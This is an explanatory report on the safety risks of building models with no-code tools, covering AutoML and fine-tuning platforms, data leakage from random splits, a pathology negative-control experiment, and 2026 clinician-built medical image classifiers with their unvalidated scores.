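# Safety risks when non-experts build and deploy models through no-code tools

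## How people build models without code, and what can go wrong

A no-code tool for machine learning lets a person train or adapt a model through menus and file uploads, without programming. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the function reproduces a set of examples. This work used to require a programmer who knew some statistics. Cloud companies and open-source projects now offer tools that do the programming, so people with no background in the field can predict which customers will leave, sort photographs or teach a chatbot a shop's delivery terms. However, the tools provide much less of the judgement about data and testing that a trained person would, and most of the safety problems start with that gap.

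### Two kinds of tool

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses and tunes a prediction model for whatever dataset the user supplies. Google Cloud's *AutoML beginner's guide* divides the work into gathering and preparing data, then training, evaluating and deploying the model. Suppose a retailer wants to predict which customers will buy a jacket next year. It uploads a table with one row per customer, marks the column to predict (the target), leaves the other columns as inputs (the features) and starts training. The software tries many combinations of model type and settings, keeps the best and displays a page of scores. If the scores look good, the retailer can put the model into use with a few more clicks. The dataset can be small. For a yes-or-no question, Google recommends 50 rows for every feature, and for images it sets a minimum of 100 per label.

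No-code fine-tuning starts instead from a language model that a company has already trained on a large body of text, and trains it further on a smaller set of examples so that its answers come to resemble them. AWS's *Fine-tune foundation models* describes how this works in Amazon's SageMaker Canvas. The builder uploads a table with a column of questions and a column of desired answers; one sample row pairs a question about shipping terms with the price of delivery. AWS recommends at least 100 rows and cuts any entry longer than 512 characters. The builder then picks up to three base models from a menu, indicates which column is which, and clicks "Fine-tune".

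Most of the large prediction tools are still on sale in late 2026. Google offers AutoML for images and tables as part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), according to Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models*. It shut down AutoML for text and video in mid-2025 and directs those users to fine-tune its Gemini models instead. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Canvas* presents Canvas as a way to get predictions without writing code. Canvas was not among the many services Amazon cut in June 2026, according to Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026), and in mid-November it was still absent from *Services in Sunset*, AWS's list of products it is closing. Microsoft is retiring Custom Vision, its tool for building image classifiers, but will support existing customers until 25 September 2028. Microsoft's *What is Custom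 Vision?* recommends AutoML in Azure Machine Learning as one replacement, which also has a no-code option.

Fine-tuning tools have come and gone quickly. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Databricks, a data-platform company, planned to remove its menu-driven version on 14 August 2026, according to its *Create a training run using the Foundation Model Fine-tuning UI (deprecated)*. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, was still advertising its AutoTrain tool in July 2026 on its page *Create powerful AI models without code*, but Starlog's *AutoTrain Advanced* quotes a notice from the project saying that it is no longer maintained. Canvas is still available, but the base models in its manual are old ones such as Falcon and Flan-T5.

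The newer tools run on the builder's own machine. In March, Unsloth (2026) released Unsloth Studio, a free, open-source program that is still in beta. It can train more than 500 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. The program can turn PDFs and Word files into a training set, so the builder doesn't have to write question-answer pairs. Presets fill in the recommended settings, and the builder can chat with the trained model and the base model side by side before exporting the trained one.

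Coding agents are starting to make even menus unnecessary. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes giving Anthropic's Claude instructions for choosing the hardware, submitting the training job and publishing the finished model. The Decoder's *Amazon brings agentic fine-tuning to SageMaker* reports that Amazon has added an agent that works from a plain-language description of the task, though Amazon aims it at developers.

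### Training, testing and the scores on the screen

A model can reproduce its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, so the software holds some examples back from training. By default, Google's AutoML randomly assigns 80% of the examples to a training set, from which the model learns its weights. Another 10% form the validation set, which the software uses to compare candidate versions and adjust their settings. The last 10% form the test set, which the software keeps out of training and uses to calculate the scores it shows the builder.

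For classification and regression on tables, the platform takes another step that few beginners would guess. After computing the test scores, it trains a new model on all three sets combined, and this is the model that gets deployed, according to Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data*. This makes good use of scarce data, but it means the displayed score was measured on a similar model rather than the deployed one, and the builder would need to collect new data to test the deployed model.

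Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, such as the share of predicted jacket buyers who bought one. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model found, such as the share of actual jacket buyers it predicted. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 customers, 50 buy a jacket. A model predicts 40 buyers, and 30 of them do buy. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. It makes 30 mistakes (10 false alarms and 20 missed buyers), so its accuracy is 97%. A model that predicts "no" for every customer would still have an accuracy of 95%, but it would be useless to the retailer because its recall would be zero.

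Which metric matters most depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Google gives the example of software that blurs sensitive details in photographs. An unnecessary blur is a nuisance, but a missed credit card can lead to identity theft, so the builder should favour recall. Precision matters more for a search engine that must return only the best stock photos. *CoAutoML* (Starkova and Howley, 2026) summarises interviews indicating that non-expert builders tend to look at accuracy alone.

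### Data leakage and distribution shift

Data leakage can give a model excellent test scores but poor results in use. It occurs when the training data contain information that will not be available in use, or overlap with the test data. In Google's example, a company wants to predict who will take out a subscription next month, but its table includes a column of subscription payments from that later period. A model can make its predictions from that column alone, so it will do very well in testing and badly on real customers, whose future payments are not yet known.

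Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Google gives the example of a model that learns to classify houses from photographs taken in sunny weather and then receives photographs taken in snow. The model may have relied on the light and scenery, which have changed, so it could misclassify houses even though the labels and arithmetic are correct.

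A random test set does not reveal either fault, because the test rows also contain the payment column and the test photographs are also all sunny. Someone who knows what each column means can find the leaking column before training begins, but the problem with the photographs may go unnoticed until the first snow, months after the model has gone into use.

### Fine-tuning, safety training and LoRA

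A builder who starts from a chat model also inherits its developer's safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. A platform may add filters around the model, but the effects of safety training are stored in the model's weights, along with everything else it has learned. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so it can weaken the refusals without the builder intending it, even when none of the fine-tuning examples is harmful.

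Changing every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way around this. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W' = W + BA

If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights. For an update of rank 8, B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 weights in W. After training, the software can add BA into W and deliver an ordinary model. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *End-to-End model training and deployment with Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio* outlines this sequence. The small count is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour can change, because BA is a 4096 × 4096 matrix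 and can alter every entry of W.

Such a run now costs very little. Fine-tuning on Microsoft's Foundry platform starts at $1.70 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At roughly four characters per token, 1,000 question-answer pairs of the maximum length Canvas accepts contain about 256,000 tokens. Three passes through them would cost about $1.30, before any charge for running the finished model. A run can also be free, because Unsloth provides a notebook on Google's free Colab service that it says can train most models of up to 22 billion parameters.

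While the job runs, Canvas shows the builder a curve of the loss, which for a language model is normally the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A second curve shows perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Canvas makes the candidate with the lowest loss the default, and the builder can test and deploy only the default. Both curves measure how closely the model fits the builder's examples. A model could stop refusing everything it used to refuse while both curves fell as expected, because a table of shipping questions contains nothing that a model should refuse.

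### Who the builders are

Non-expert builders have no training in machine learning, but they are often experts in something else. Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, imagine a professor who automates the grading of open questions and clinicians who model heart or brain signals. Thys and colleagues list job prospects and curiosity among the motives for building models. Starkova and Howley's examples are journalists, teachers and citizen scientists with a local problem to solve.

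There seems to be no reliable count of the non-experts who build models without code. Thys and colleagues cite studies which found that AutoML's users are still mainly expert data scientists, so the group may be smaller than the advertising implies. If so, the main reason is probably not that non-experts can't operate the tools. When Thys and colleagues tested a simplified tool of their own on 24 people, eight of whom had never trained a model, all of them produced a working classifier for fake news.

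People found it harder to specify what a model should do and how to measure whether it does it. Starkova and Howley gave 16 self-declared novices a form with the questions that an existing AutoML system, which takes written instructions, needs answered: what the input data are, what the output should be, what the objective is, and which metric will measure success. Nobody identified the right metric. One participant described the desired output as "A number? or like a prediction". The sample was small, and a form is harder to fill in than a menu with defaults. But a default metric would only hide the builder's lack of knowledge, because the builder still has to decide whether the model's score is good enough.

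### Where an expert would step in

A trained person would normally pause the sequence of upload, train and deploy at three points, the first of which is splitting the data into training and test sets. Google recommends its random split for data that do not change over time, are fairly balanced between classes and resemble the data the model will be used on. Many real tables fail one of these conditions. With time-sensitive data, the newest rows should form the test set. If a chain of shops wants predictions for branches that are not in its data, Google advises a group split, which keeps all the rows from one shop in the same set. The same method works for rows grouped by patient, customer or site. Under a random split, the model could learn patterns specific to each shop and score well on other rows from the same shops, but that score would not show how well it predicts for a new branch.

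Google's tabular tool does not balance the classes when it splits the data, and Google warns that the test set could contain no examples of the rarer class. With 20 rare cases in 1,000 rows and a random tenth held back for testing, this would happen about one time in eight. For forecasting, the platform does take some care by automatically splitting the data by date and discarding rows that straddle two sets. For images, however, Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models* describes the random split as the easiest option and one that works well in most cases. A beginner with several pictures of each patient therefore has little reason to change it, even though pictures of the same patient could end up in both the training and test sets. Microsoft writes that Custom Vision's algorithm "calculates its own accuracy by testing itself on the same images", which, taken literally, means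 that the score is not based on any unseen data. Users who draw the workflow as a diagram can still choose an unsuitable way of testing, even if they connect the boxes in the right order, as Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*.

An expert would next pause when the headline score appears, to break it down by class and by group of people, ask which features drive the predictions, and try external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a different place, time or population. Google's beginner's guide suggests a simpler check, which is to upload a few new images and see whether the labels match expectations. That may expose a gross failure, but a handful of pictures from the same folder will not show whether the model fails on different kinds of data. Google will also close Vertex Explainable AI, its service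 for explaining predictions, in March 2027. The alternatives it names are open-source code libraries, which are of little use to somebody who chose a no-code tool. For a fine-tuned language model, the equivalent check is to send it the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers. A builder could do this in the side-by-side chat described in the Canvas instructions, but the standard results include no refusal test.

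After release, somebody has to keep comparing the incoming data with the training data, and the predictions with what later happened. A retail model trained on winter purchases will keep making confident predictions in July, even if buying habits have changed. Amazon offers SageMaker Model Monitor for this work, but closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026. Amazon also closed Clarify, which generates the downloadable evaluation report in Canvas, to new customers. Existing customers keep both, and Classmethod lists no recommended replacement for either.

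Release can also be a checkpoint. Microsoft says that an ordinary user on Foundry may fine-tune a model, but only someone with the owner's role may deploy it. If a firm assigns these roles to different people, a second person has a chance to ask how the builder tested the model. Unsloth Studio has no such checkpoint. The software runs offline and collects no usage data, which is good for privacy, and the builder can export the model as a file and run it anywhere.

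## Two platforms that reported 80% accuracy on a meaningless task

An experiment in Bern shows how much a random split can raise the score a builder sees when the data contain several pictures of each patient. In *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*, the pathologists Jungo and Hewer (2023) report training two commercial tools, Google AutoML and Microsoft Custom Vision, on microscope images of brain tissue. They began in autumn 2018 and used only the tools' menus. Most of their tasks were real diagnostic questions, but one was deliberately meaningless, and both tools reported an accuracy of about 80% on it.

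### The real tasks

Jungo and Hewer scanned stained slides from their own laboratory and took up to 14 snapshots of each case, choosing areas that showed the disease. They uploaded the snapshots, gave each one a tag and started training.

A glioma is a tumour that grows from the brain's supporting cells, while a metastasis has spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body. Gliosis is a reaction of brain tissue that can resemble a tumour. Astrocytomas and oligodendrogliomas are two kinds of glioma that even experienced specialists find hard to tell apart by eye, but a genetic test distinguishes them.

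| Task | Cases | Images | Google's score | Microsoft's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma or metastasis | 178 | 1,793 | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| Astrocytoma or gliosis | 126 | 1,056 | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Astrocytoma or oligodendroglioma | 121 | 1,216 | 88.6% | 83.5% |

The platforms reported these figures themselves. Every image received exactly one of two tags, so overall precision and recall were equal, and each figure is also the share of images the model classified correctly.

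Jungo and Hewer checked the platforms' scores for gliomas and metastases by retraining the models without 28 of the cases and then testing them on 288 images from those cases. Google's model correctly classified 95% of the gliomas and 95% of the metastases in one run, and 96% and 98% in another. Microsoft's correctly classified 98% and 97%, so the platforms' scores had been about right. Jungo and Hewer call this external validation, but the held-out cases came from the same laboratory and scanner as the training cases, and they accept that the models might not transfer to other laboratories.

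The few mistakes were hard to spot. Both platforms give each prediction a certainty score, and the scores for wrong answers averaged between 79% and 92%, depending on the platform and the run.

### Even and odd case numbers

A negative control tests a method on a task where there is nothing to find. Jungo and Hewer sorted images of a single tumour type, astrocytoma, by whether the laboratory's serial number for the case was even or odd. They had 251 images from 26 even-numbered cases and 249 from 25 odd-numbered ones. The serial number has no effect on the tissue, so a sound model should get about half the images right. Google's platform reported 80.8% accuracy, and Microsoft's reported 78%.

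Jungo and Hewer then tried both models on new images. Google's model got 82% of the odd images right but only 34% of the even ones, an average of 58%. Microsoft's got 88% and 6%, an average of 47%. Random guessing would average 50%. Both models scored well on odd images because they answered "odd" most of the time. If the new images were evenly divided, Microsoft's model gave that answer for 91% of them.

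Jungo and Hewer describe these results as pure chance. Google's 58% is a little high for that, but predictions for images from the same case tend to be right or wrong together, so a few lucky cases could explain the difference.

A builder who saw only the platforms' scores would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Microsoft's platform scored 78% on the meaningless task, less than six points below its score for telling astrocytomas from oligodendrogliomas.

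### How the score could reach 80%

The likeliest explanation is data leakage between images of the same case, which would work as follows:

1. Each case had about ten images (500 images from 51 cases). All ten carried the same tag, because a case has only one number.
2. Images from one case look alike. They show the same tumour, probably with the same shade of stain.
3. The platform divided the images at random, without regard to the cases. Most of a case's images went into training, and one or two might go into the test set.
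4. During training, the model learned to associate the look of each case with its tag.
5. A test image from the same case had the same look, so the model could give the right tag without knowing anything about even and odd numbers. With a new case it could only guess.

The Google product of that period split images automatically and at random, with 80% for training, according to *Artificial intelligence model for analyzing colonic endoscopy images*, a medical study that used it. Suppose a test image has nine siblings from the same case. Each sibling has a 0.2 chance of staying out of the training set, so the chance that all nine stay out is

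0.2⁹ ≈ 0.0000005

or about 5 in 10 million. On average, about seven of the nine are in the training set. For practical purposes, every test image came from a case that the model had already seen.

The scores were presumably below 100% because the match was imperfect. If a model recognises the case in a share r of the test images and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)/2. Google's 80.8% gives an r of about 0.62, so recognising the case in about five of every eight images would have been enough to reach that score.

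Another of the Bern controls is consistent with this explanation. Jungo and Hewer took 67 astrocytoma cases and split each case's images evenly between two classes, with 335 images in each class. Recognising the case no longer helped, because every case appeared in both classes. Google's score fell to 45.3% and Microsoft's to 45.5%. Leakage would push the scores slightly below 50%. If a case has five images in each class and one of the ten goes into the test set, four of the remaining nine are in the same class as the test image and five are in the other. However, a gap of five points could also be due to chance.

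Jungo and Hewer attribute the 80% to overfitting, presumably to random differences between the cases. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. Overfitting alone would not produce a good score on held-out images unless those images shared the same accidental details. Elsewhere, Jungo and Hewer observe that the platforms' training and test images came from the same cases, and suggest that this is why a greater variety of cases did not improve the scores. They do not use this overlap to explain the result for even and odd numbers, so that connection is an inference.

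Microsoft's Custom Vision does not seem to score a model on its own training images, although its *Quickstart*, read literally, implies that it does. A model that had memorised those images would have done well even with each case in both classes, and Microsoft's did not. A forum user, GGG9, wrote in *Model selection metric in Custom Vision* that the documentation described k-fold cross-validation, in which the software divides the images into k parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others. With five parts, each model trains on 80% of the images, so the calculation above would apply to Microsoft too.

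### The same effect in models that researchers programmed

Researchers who write their own code can make the same mistake. In *AI slipping on tiles*, Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) measured its effect by giving patients random labels and cutting their tissue images into small tiles, so that all the tiles from one patient shared a fake label. With eight fake tumour types, guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time. Their model was right 32% of the time when they split the data tile by tile, and 10% when they split it by patient.

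With the true labels for the eight types, one of their models had a test accuracy of 94% under the tile split and 64% under the patient split. When the task was to name the organ a tile came from, the results were almost perfect under both splits. A leaky split adds little to the score when the real differences are easy to see. That may be why the Bern models for gliomas and metastases did as well on new cases as the platforms had reported.

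Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, found a larger gap in error rates using heart scans of 45 patients with four diagnoses (including "healthy"). The error rate was 2% when the test images came from patients also in the training set, and 47% when they came from other patients. A model trained to identify the patient was wrong only 1.5% of the time, so patients were easier to recognise than diseases. The 47% is a rough figure because the test used only one patient per diagnosis. Glavaški and Velicki also describe their set-up as an exaggerated example.

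A model can get a perfect diagnostic score just by recognising the person. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* describes a classifier trained only to identify people from their brain-wave recordings. The researchers then looked up the diagnosis of each person the classifier identified, which separated people with depression from the others without error. The recordings also seemed to contain real information about depression, since a model tested on new people still performed well.

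This leaves the results on the harder Bern tasks in doubt, because Jungo and Hewer present detailed new-case results only for gliomas and metastases. Case recognition may account for part of the 84% to 89% scores on astrocytomas and oligodendrogliomas. Jungo and Hewer report that these scores rose to 88.5% and 90.9% after they removed 26 cases that pathologists had originally found ambiguous, which suggests that the models were using real features of the tumours. But removing cases also leaves fewer to recognise, which can by itself raise a score that depends partly on case recognition.

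### A negative control that any builder can run

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) turned the negative control into a formal test in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They took repeated smartphone recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease, shuffled the diagnoses between people, gave all of a person's recordings the same shuffled diagnosis, and split the recordings at random. They did this 1,000 times and compared the results with the score for the true diagnoses.

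Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5. For voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled diagnoses gave AUCs centred on 0.95, and the true diagnoses did no better, because the model was mostly recognising voices. For screen-tapping data from the same number of people, the true diagnoses gave a higher AUC than nearly all the shuffled ones, so that model had also learned something about the disease. The shuffled scores fell as the number of people rose, since a larger group is harder to memorise.

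A builder can run a simpler version through the menus of a no-code tool:

1. List the patients, and assign half of them at random to group A and half to group B. For other data, use customers, machines or shops.
2. Tag every image or row with its patient's group.
3. Train a model with the same settings and the same kind of split as the real one.
4. Compare the score with 50%. With 50 unrelated test images, luck will usually keep it between about 36% and 64%.

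A score well above that range means that the split is leaking and the real model's score is probably too high. One random assignment can mislead, so the test is worth repeating; Bussola and colleagues ran five trials. If the builder then splits the data by patient, the score on the fake groups should fall to about 50%. The test does not directly suit data in which one person's label can change, such as from mild disease in one recording to severe in another.

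Passing this test does not rule out other shortcuts. Jungo and Hewer trained a model on a few images of lung and liver, and it seemed to tell them apart well. But it classified a small piece of liver on an empty background as lung, probably because it relied on how much of the image the tissue filled. Testing with random groups would not expose this shortcut, because it depends on the true labels. Adding a few images of liver next to empty space fixed the problem, but noticing it required someone who knew what liver looks like.

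Slides can also show which hospital they came from. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites work that identified the source of a slide almost perfectly from the image. If most of the tumours came from one hospital and most of the healthy tissue from another, even splitting the data by patient would give too high a score.

### What the tools offered, and what remains of them

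Google's platform caught one of the Bern controls, in which Jungo and Hewer tried to train a model on 100 images in one class and the same images, rotated by 180 degrees, in the other. It identified the copies, so the experiment could not go ahead. Microsoft's platform accepted them and scored 57.5%. But a check for copies would not detect ten different snapshots of the same tumour. Microsoft does warn Custom Vision users that a model will learn from "arbitrary characteristics that your images have in common", and suggests testing it with additional data.

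Despite the control results, Jungo and Hewer judged both platforms accurate enough to be potentially useful. They suggest low-risk work where other evidence can correct a mistake, such as labelling image archives or deciding which laboratory test to order first. This seems reasonable if the model has stayed accurate on new cases. They also recommend the tools for teaching pathologists about machine learning. They advise using several hundred images per class, rather than Microsoft's minimum of 30 per tag, because small training sets inflated the reported accuracy.

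Google Cloud deprecated the old AutoML Vision on 23 January 2023, eleven days before the Bern paper came out, and shut it down on 31 July 2024. Microsoft had announced Custom Vision's retirement by October 2025, when Pruteanu (2025) posted the notice in *How to migrate stamp and signature detection from customvision.ai?*.

In Google's current image tool, a builder can override the random split and keep all of a patient's images in the same set without writing code. Google Cloud's *Train an image classification model* lists the split settings under "Advanced options". The builder chooses a manual split and marks each image for training, validation or testing, either in the upload file or by selecting images in a list. Google Cloud says the tool leaves unmarked images out of training. The builder also needs a record of which image belongs to which patient. Jungo and Hewer found this difficult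 to reconstruct afterwards because both platforms displayed the misclassified images without their file names.

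## Medical image classifiers built by clinicians in 2026

The Bern pathologists photographed slides from their own laboratory, so they could in principle trace every image to a patient. Several clinical teams that built no-code models in 2026 downloaded public image collections without patient identifiers, so they could not split the images by patient or find out how much leakage had raised their scores.

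One group, working mainly at medical schools in California, published three such studies in under six weeks, all using Google's AutoML tool on Vertex AI. The group trained one model to recognise broken bones in X-rays (*Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs*, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues, 2026). It trained a second to classify retinal photographs for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve (*Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, Bachir, Bachir and colleagues, 2026), and a third to classify brain scans (*Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues, 2026).

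In *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema*, Shenoy, Samra and colleagues (2026) in Leicester used their own hospital's records to train models on three platforms to recognise papilledema. This is a swelling where the optic nerve enters the eye, and it indicates raised pressure in the skull.

| Task | Data | Split | Headline score | What the team could not check |
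|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone fractures | 420 X-rays | Supplied with the data | Average precision 0.987 | Patient overlap, which bones the images show |
| Glaucoma that needs referral | 9,540 retinal photographs | By image | Average precision 0.974 | Overlap of patients or of a patient's two eyes |
| Five rare brain diseases | 1,988 MRI images | Random, by image | Average precision 1.000 | Patient overlap, scanners, diagnoses |
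| Papilledema | 813 images of 289 patients | By patient | AUC 0.90 on the best platform | Which parts of an image the models relied on |

None of the four studies included external validation.

### The fracture model

The 420 X-rays came from two hospital laboratories. According to labels verified by a surgeon, 130 showed a fracture and 290 did not. Bachir and colleagues downloaded a version from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, that was already divided into 336 images for training, 42 for validation and 42 for testing. They could not establish who had divided the images or how many patients the images came from. The Kaggle version left out duplicate files, but two different X-rays of the same wrist could still have been placed in different sets.

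Google's platform trained a model to recognise fractures in medical images in 1 hour and 48 minutes, without anyone writing code. The platform reported an average precision of 0.987 out of a possible 1. This metric summarises precision and recall across all confidence thresholds, where the threshold is the certainty a prediction needs before the platform accepts it. At the default threshold of 0.5, overall precision and recall were both 90.5%, but the model recognised only 77% of the fractures, compared with 97% of the normal images.

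The two results are compatible because the model generally gave broken bones a higher fracture score than intact ones, with an average precision of 0.972 for fractures alone, but still scored some broken bones below the 0.5 threshold. A lower threshold would probably have caught more fractures and raised more false alarms. Bachir and colleagues did not adjust it. A builder who used the test results to choose a new threshold would need fresh images to measure how well it worked.

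The team kept the percentages but not the image counts behind them, and declined to reconstruct those counts. However, only one set of whole numbers fits all the published figures. An overall score of 90.5% on 42 images means the model classified 38 correctly and four incorrectly. If 13 of the 42 images showed a fracture, the model found 10 of them (76.9%) and correctly classified 28 of the 29 normal images (96.6%).

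The 77% is therefore based on 13 images, and one more missed fracture would have reduced it to 69%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 92%, and even that range is valid only if the 13 images are unrelated.

Bachir and colleagues then deployed the model to an online endpoint, an address where users or other software can send images and receive predictions. They submitted four X-rays, and the model classified them all correctly, with confidence scores between 94.8% and 98.8%. They later removed the endpoint to save money, and wrote that a model with this miss rate is unsuitable for independent diagnosis. But four confident, correct answers could easily reassure a less careful builder, and Google's beginner's guide recommends this kind of spot check. Even with randomly chosen images, a model with these error rates would classify two fractures and two normal X-rays all correctly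 about 56% of the time (0.77² × 0.97²).

### Glaucoma and rare brain diseases

The glaucoma model had a much larger test set of 954 photographs. It correctly identified 91% of the eyes that needed referral to a specialist and 94% of those that did not, and chance could change these figures by only two or three points. But a larger test set does not prevent leakage. Bachir and colleagues divided the photographs by image, so a person's left eye could be in the training set and the right eye in the test set. They also used the dataset's labels without checking them.

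Bachir and colleagues did check the brain scans for duplicates. They computed a digital fingerprint of each of the 2,000 files and found 12, some in different parts of the dataset's ready-made split. After removing the duplicates, they let the platform divide the remaining images at random. The model then classified all 200 test images correctly.

A fingerprint matches only identical files, so it misses neighbouring slices from one MRI examination, which can look almost the same. The dataset has about 400 images of each disease, but its documentation does not give the number of patients. If there were only a few dozen patients per disease, nearly every test image would have had another image from the same patient in the training set, as in Bern. Nobody can run the negative control used in Bern on these data either, because it requires knowing which images came from the same patient.

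The perfect score could be genuine, since the five diseases affect the brain in very different ways, and Bachir and colleagues point out that another team's custom-built network did almost as well on the same images. However, both models could have benefited from the same overlap, or from differences in contrast, cropping or scanner. Every test image also showed one of the five diseases, so the result gives no indication of how the model would classify a healthy brain.

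In *Code-free automated machine learning for OCT-based classification of vitreoretinal interface diseases*, Ferro Desideri, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) used 434 public retinal scans and Vertex AI's default random split, and reported an average precision of 0.988. They say that no test image appeared in the training set, but acknowledge that scans of the same eye may have appeared in both. Their lowest figure, a precision of 83.3% for one type of retinal hole, is consistent with only five test examples of that condition and one false alarm. *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs* (2026) did not screen the whole dataset for duplicates or keep the outputs for the eight images the model got wrong, so those mistakes could not be investigated.

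### A team that split by patient

Shenoy and colleagues chose Amazon Rekognition, Medic Mind and Google Vertex because all three let them decide which images to use for training and which for testing. They split the images by patient, with 80% of patients in the training set and 20% in the test set. This mattered because many patients had several scans, taken as the swelling got better or worse.

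The models had to distinguish papilledema from healthy eyes and from drusen, deposits in the optic nerve head that can look like swelling. Missing papilledema can mean missing a brain tumour, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary lumbar puncture. Amazon's model had an AUC of 0.90 for papilledema, Google's 0.88 and Medic Mind's 0.82. Amazon's and Google's models each classified two of 65 papilledema images as normal, and Medic Mind's classified six as normal. The team also trained models to grade how severe the swelling was, but the paper gives two different AUCs for Amazon's model, 0.90 in the abstract and 0.94 in the text.

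These scores are lower than the Californian group's, but the gap cannot be attributed to the group split because the diseases and metrics also differ. The split does remove one reason to doubt the lower scores. The Californian group could have split its data the same way in Google's tool if its datasets had included patient identifiers.

The Leicester team had little experience of programming for machine learning, but it still used a Python package to convert the scans into ordinary image files and a custom script to calculate the scores.

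### What changes at another hospital

A group split tests a model on new patients from the same source. At another hospital, the scanner may produce images with different contrast or resolution, and the patients may be older or have other illnesses absent from the training data. These distribution shifts can make the model wrong more often.

The share of patients who are sick, called the prevalence, can also change. This alters how far a doctor can trust an alarm, even if the model is as good as before at recognising each class. Sensitivity is the recall for sick patients, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that the model classifies as healthy. If p is the prevalence, the share of alarms that are right is

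precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

In the fracture dataset, 31% of the images showed a fracture. Suppose a clinic used the model on patients of whom only 5% had one, and that sensitivity stayed at 77% and specificity at 97%. For 10,000 X-rays, the results would be:

| | 31% have a fracture | 5% have a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found | 2,387 | 385 |
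| Fractures missed | 713 | 115 |
| False alarms | 207 | 285 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 92% | 57% |

The fall from 92% to 57% comes entirely from the change in prevalence. Negative results become more reliable, with fractures in about 10% of the images that the model classifies as normal in the first case and about 1% in the second.

The effect is larger for the glaucoma model, because half of its images showed eyes that needed referral. About 94% of its alarms would be correct at that prevalence, but only about 44% would be at a prevalence of 5%. Bachir and colleagues warn that the disease is much rarer in real screening. A builder can do this calculation by hand but needs to know the clinic's prevalence, which the platform cannot work out from the uploaded images.

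### Results on outside data

Some earlier no-code models did undergo external validation. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) used Google's AutoML to train a model on about 174,000 photographs from UK Biobank, a large research study of volunteers. Predicting sex from these photographs has no clinical use, but it tests the method well because eye specialists cannot do it. The model was right 86.5% of the time on later Biobank participants and 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

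Disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina, probably accounts for most of this drop. Moorfields used a different camera, and its patients were older and had more eye disease. Among eyes photographed with that camera, accuracy was 69.4% for those with foveal disease and 85.4% for those without it. Leakage between images of the same person does not explain the drop, because Korot and colleagues had kept each participant's photographs in the same set.

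Two teams used Teachable Machine, a free Google tool that trains image classifiers in a web browser. Singla, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Breast Cancer Histopathological Image Classification*, trained a model on 380 images of breast tissue. Its accuracy was 88.3% on 60 images held back from the same collection and 76.9% on 39 images from elsewhere. With so few images, the gap could be due to chance. It is more worrying that the model found only five of the nine invasive cancer cases in the outside images. One sentence in the paper says it found all nine, but the paper's own table and the overall accuracy contradict this.

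Chen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A deep learning-based algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis detection in chest radiography*, trained a model to distinguish chest X-rays showing tuberculosis from normal ones. Its sensitivity was 96% on images the platform had held back from training and 65% at their hospital in Taiwan. The 96% figure was probably also too high because they had trained the model at least ten times and kept the most accurate version.

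Chen and colleagues then averaged its output with that of a second model, trained to detect any abnormality. The combined model had an AUC of 0.951 when the hospital's test images showed either tuberculosis or normal lungs. When they added patients with pneumonia and other conditions, the AUC fell to 0.758, and the model flagged 48% of the people who did not have tuberculosis. Lung specialists also did worse on the harder mix in a smaller comparison, so the drop was not due to the model alone. Chen and colleagues released the combined model as a public web application, which can make it subject to medical-device law.

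Other no-code models have held up better. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024) describes one for diabetic eye disease that was 97% accurate on both its own data and outside data. Another identified the stages of cataract surgery in videos. On outside videos, its precision fell from 81% to 54.2% but its accuracy fell only from 96% to 93%, so checking accuracy alone would have missed most of the deterioration.

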